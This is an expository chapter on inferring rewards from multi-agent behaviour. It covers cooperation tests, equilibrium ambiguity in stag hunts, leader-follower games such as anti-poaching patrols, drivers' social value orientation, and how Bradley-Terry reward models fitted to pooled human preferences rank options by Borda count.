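Suppose the table is too heavy for one mover. Each mover gets a reward of 2 if the table reaches the van, minus 1 for effort if they lift. One is already lifting. If the other helps, both get 1; otherwise, the one standing aside gets 0 and the one lifting gets −1. Helping therefore raises the helper's reward by 1 and the colleague's by 2, so a selfish mover and one who maximises the sum would both help.

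A job for which only the colleague earns money separates the two explanations:

| Who earns money | Effect of helping on the helper | Effect on the colleague | Selfish mover | Mover with a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1 | +2 | Helps | Helps |
| Only the colleague | −1 | +2 | Stands aside | Helps |

An observer who doesn't know β can't tell whether a mover is selfish or has a shared reward just by counting how often they help with the table. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a selfish mover helps 73% of the time and one with a shared reward helps 95% of the time, but a selfish mover with β = 3 also helps 95% of the time. The observer can tell the two movers with the 95% rate apart by watching them when only the colleague earns money. The selfish mover then helps 5% of the time, and the mover with the shared reward helps 73% of the time.

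Even help that lowers the helper's own reward can have a selfish explanation. If the colleague will return the favour tomorrow, the helper gives up 1 now and gains 2 later. A better test would be the last job the two do together, when the favour can no longer be returned. The observer may also want a job where helping takes 3 from the helper and gives the colleague 2, to distinguish someone who maximises the sum of their rewards, and would refuse, from someone who cares only about the colleague and would help.

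An observer can create such situations by taking part. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies an agent that tries different policies over many episodes and watches how its partner responds. A reward remains possible only if it makes all of those responses optimal, so each new policy can rule out rewards that fit the earlier responses. As with a single optimal agent, the scale of the reward and any added constant remain unknown.

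### Several equilibria, one observation

Inferring rewards is harder in a game because the value of an agent's action depends on what the others do. In a large market, prices can summarise the others' behaviour. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car owners that used an equilibrium model of owning and trading cars. A small group has no such summary, so the observer has to assume an equilibrium concept, a rule for which combinations of policies are reasonable given the agents' rewards. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, but a game can have several Nash equilibria, and the observer may see only one.

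*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates the problem with two hunters who always hunt stag together. If this is a Nash equilibrium, neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other still hunts stag. But we can't tell from their behaviour what a hunter would get if the other hunted hare. The table shows one hunter's reward in three games consistent with this behaviour. The first is an ordinary stag hunt, and the other two are the paper's examples.

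| Both hunt stag | Stag, while the other hunts hare | Hare, while the other hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Equilibria without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both stag, or both hare |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Both stag |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | Both stag, or one of each |

A robot that inferred the third game might hunt hare and expect its partner to keep hunting stag, since the partner would get −1 for stag and −10 for hare. If the hunters were actually playing the first game, the partner would switch to hare, and both would get 1 instead of 2. All optimal policies for a single agent have the same value, but two equilibria of the same game can differ in value. The observer also can't be sure that the hunters' interests agree.

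Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming that each agent also receives a bonus for randomness, as in maximum causal entropy. They say this makes the equilibrium unique, but in general that requires enough randomness. In the first game, a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability p gains 2p − 1 by choosing stag. With β = 1, the hunters' expectations match their behaviour only if both hunt stag half the time. With less randomness, at β = 4, they could settle on hunting stag 98% of the time or hare 98% of the time. Data requirements also grow quickly with the number of agents, because the number of samples in their guarantee for Nash equilibria is proportional to the number of joint actions.

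Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a different equilibrium concept. In their model, agents take turns revising their actions, each using the Boltzmann formula and treating the others' current actions as fixed, until the probabilities of the joint actions stop changing. For example, two hunters might share a reward of 2 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, they end up both hunting stag 61% of the time, both hunting hare 22% of the time and choosing different animals 17% of the time. The observer therefore has one distribution to compare with the data and doesn't need to pick an equilibrium.

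Fitting the whole distribution is too hard in large games, so Yu and colleagues fit each agent's choices given what the others did. Each agent has its own reward network, trained against an imitating policy as in the single-agent adversarial methods. They tested this on 200 recorded episodes of simulated agents. When three agents had to reach three landmarks, the imitators' average return was −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −52.8 for an earlier imitation method. In a competitive task, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for the earlier method.

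In the cooperative tasks, the algorithm did not know that the agents shared a reward, but the rewards it learned for them were highly correlated. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the agents were unselfish. Two movers who are each paid to move a table would also appear to have similar rewards, and the experiments did not include a situation where an agent had to give something up to help another.

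A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that an agent can use the inferred reward to play well. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) tested this by having agents with rewards from different inference methods play each other in a simulated ball game, with 5,000 rounds per comparison. In some comparisons, neither agent could score using the reward it had learned.

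### Changing one's own behaviour to learn more

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, also judge an inferred reward by the decisions it leads to. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds, as when rangers choose how to patrol a park and poachers decide where to go. The follower is Boltzmann-rational:

P(b) ∝ exp(β Σₐ μ(a) r(a, b))

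Here μ(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a, and r(a, b) is the follower's reward when it responds with b. The leader knows its own reward and β but not r.

Suppose r is a weighted sum of d known features, and the follower has B actions. Observing the follower's responses to one leader policy reveals only B − 1 independent ratios of action probabilities. If B − 1 is less than d, no number of observations is enough to recover all the weights exactly. For example, if the leader and follower have two actions each and every combination has its own reward, there are four unknown rewards and only one ratio.

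The missing information can be what the leader needs. Suppose all the elephants are in the south of a park, so the rangers want poachers to go north. Some poachers avoid patrols, while others follow them, perhaps because the rangers' tracks lead to animals. The table shows how often each kind of poacher goes north if β = 4 and the rewards for north and south differ by at most 0.5.

| Share of days the rangers patrol the south | Poachers who avoid patrols | Poachers who follow patrols |
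|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 88% | 12% |

Rangers who have always divided their days evenly can't tell which of two kinds of poacher they face, even with a century of records. Whatever patrol they choose next, they will fall at least 38 percentage points short of the best possible result against one of the two kinds. Bergerault and colleagues use a game with this structure to prove that data from a single leader policy can be insufficient both for recovering the reward and for choosing a good policy. A few weeks of patrolling mostly in the south would show the rangers which kind of poacher they face.

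They therefore aim to learn a reward that predicts the follower's responses well enough for the leader to choose a nearly optimal policy. This reward can differ from the follower's true reward in ways that don't affect the follower's choices. For example, if southern patrols annoy poachers equally wherever the poachers go, the rangers don't need to know about that annoyance.

Their algorithm works as follows:

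1. The leader tries a planned set of policies to get a rough estimate of the weights.
2. It fits the weights that make all the responses so far most probable.
3. It picks the policy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most.
4. It observes one response and goes back to step 2.

After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, the leader's expected loss from using the estimated reward is at most proportional to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. Making four times as many observations therefore roughly halves this bound. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can achieve a faster rate, even if it chooses its policies adaptively. The guarantee requires a first step whose length grows exponentially with β and with the largest weights allowed. In the experiments, the leader made at most 50 observations in that step, and skipping it made little difference.

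They tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers had 23 patrol schedules and poachers had 23 places to go. The reward had three unknown weights, for the value of a place, how much the patrols covered it, and the product of the two. The comparison included methods that used only observations of poachers responding to a fixed patrol policy that was already optimal or in equilibrium. Rangers who don't know the poachers' reward would not have such a policy to start from.

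After 1,600 observed responses, the algorithm did about as well as the best of these methods on the rangers' original goal. When the rangers changed their priorities and used the same estimated reward to plan new patrols, the algorithm did better than all of these methods. It also did better than choosing patrol policies at random. With 23 places and three weights, one fixed patrol policy could in principle identify the reward. The algorithm's advantage in this test therefore probably comes from using limited observations well, not from overcoming the impossibility in the simpler example.

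The theory covers two players who each make one choice per round, and the poachers were simulated. It also assumes that the follower responds only to the current policy, but real poachers who realised that the rangers were learning from them might go north for a few weeks to draw patrols away from the elephants. A patrol chosen to gather information may also leave animals unprotected.

### How much a driver cares about others

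People often fall between pure selfishness and a fully shared reward. Agents can be built with a chosen weight on others' payoffs, and an observer can try to estimate that weight in people. Wilko Schwarting, Alyssa Pierson and colleagues did this for drivers in 2019, using a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. They write a driver's utility as

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × others' reward

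At φ = 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. Suppose that letting another car merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the other driver's by 2. Letting it in is worthwhile if 2 sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which is true for angles above about 27°. That threshold is equivalent to a weight of 2/3 on one's own reward, the level at which the two robots in the hallway would start to cooperate.

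An observer can estimate φ by comparing the driver's motion with the motion expected for each angle. Suppose angles of 0° and 45° are equally likely at first and β = 1. A selfish driver (0°) lets the car in 27% of the time, and a driver at 45° does so 67% of the time. After seeing the driver make room once, the observer raises the probability of 45° from 50% to 71%. Schwarting and colleagues combined this kind of estimate with a game in which each driver responds to the other. A self-driving car can use the resulting predictions to plan its path within safety limits.

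According to a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, including social value orientation reduced prediction error by 25% in a test on 92 merges by human drivers. The study also covered left turns across oncoming traffic. The result shows that the angle helps predict drivers' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about their motives. A model built on the assumption that everyone wants to go fast would rate a driver as generous even if they made room because they dislike driving fast. As with the movers, an observer could tell these motives apart only by seeing the driver in situations where speed and generosity lead to different actions.

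### One reward fitted to many people

So far the observer has known who did what, but developers of language models often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward to all of them. The Bradley-Terry model then treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's random error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the number of options a person ranks below it, averaged over everyone.

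Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either of the others. A's Borda count is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 and C's is 0.4. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward if the data include every pair equally often.

Training ends when the model's predicted total share of wins for each option equals the option's total share in the data, which is its Borda count. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, so the rewards must rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

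| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A's total is 1.2 in both columns, although none of the individual predictions is right. No assignment of one number to each response could reproduce all three percentages, so more comparisons from the same people wouldn't help.

B may be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. If each step in the ranking is worth the same to everyone, B also has the higher average value. But suppose A is worth 10 to the majority, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, while the minority values B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. Then A has an average value of 6 and B has 1.4. Consistent people would give the same answers in both cases, so the comparisons don't show which choice is better.

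The result also depends on which options people compare. Without C, A wins 60% to 40%. Adding C makes B the winner, even though everyone prefers B to C. A developer who chooses which responses people see can therefore change which one the reward model scores highest, perhaps without meaning to.

*Distributional Preference Learning* addresses this by estimating a distribution of possible rewards for each response. In the example, the model could give B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, while A gets 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. These rewards reproduce all three percentages, and the wide spread for A shows that people disagree about it. A cautious developer could then choose B to avoid a response that many people dislike.

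However, the comparisons don't determine the distribution. Raising A's higher reward from 2 to 3 fits them just as well, but it moves A's average from 0.8, which is below B's reward, to 1.4, which is above it. Careless answers from people who agree could also produce a spread. And a developer who always avoids the worst case gives a dissatisfied minority a lot of influence over everyone else's responses.

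Developers could instead record who made each comparison and fit a separate reward for each person or group. This takes many more comparisons per person and requires keeping data about individuals. Separate rewards work well when each person can get their own response. If everyone must get the same response, someone still has to choose how to combine the rewards. With these rankings, majority rule selects A, while the Borda count selects B.
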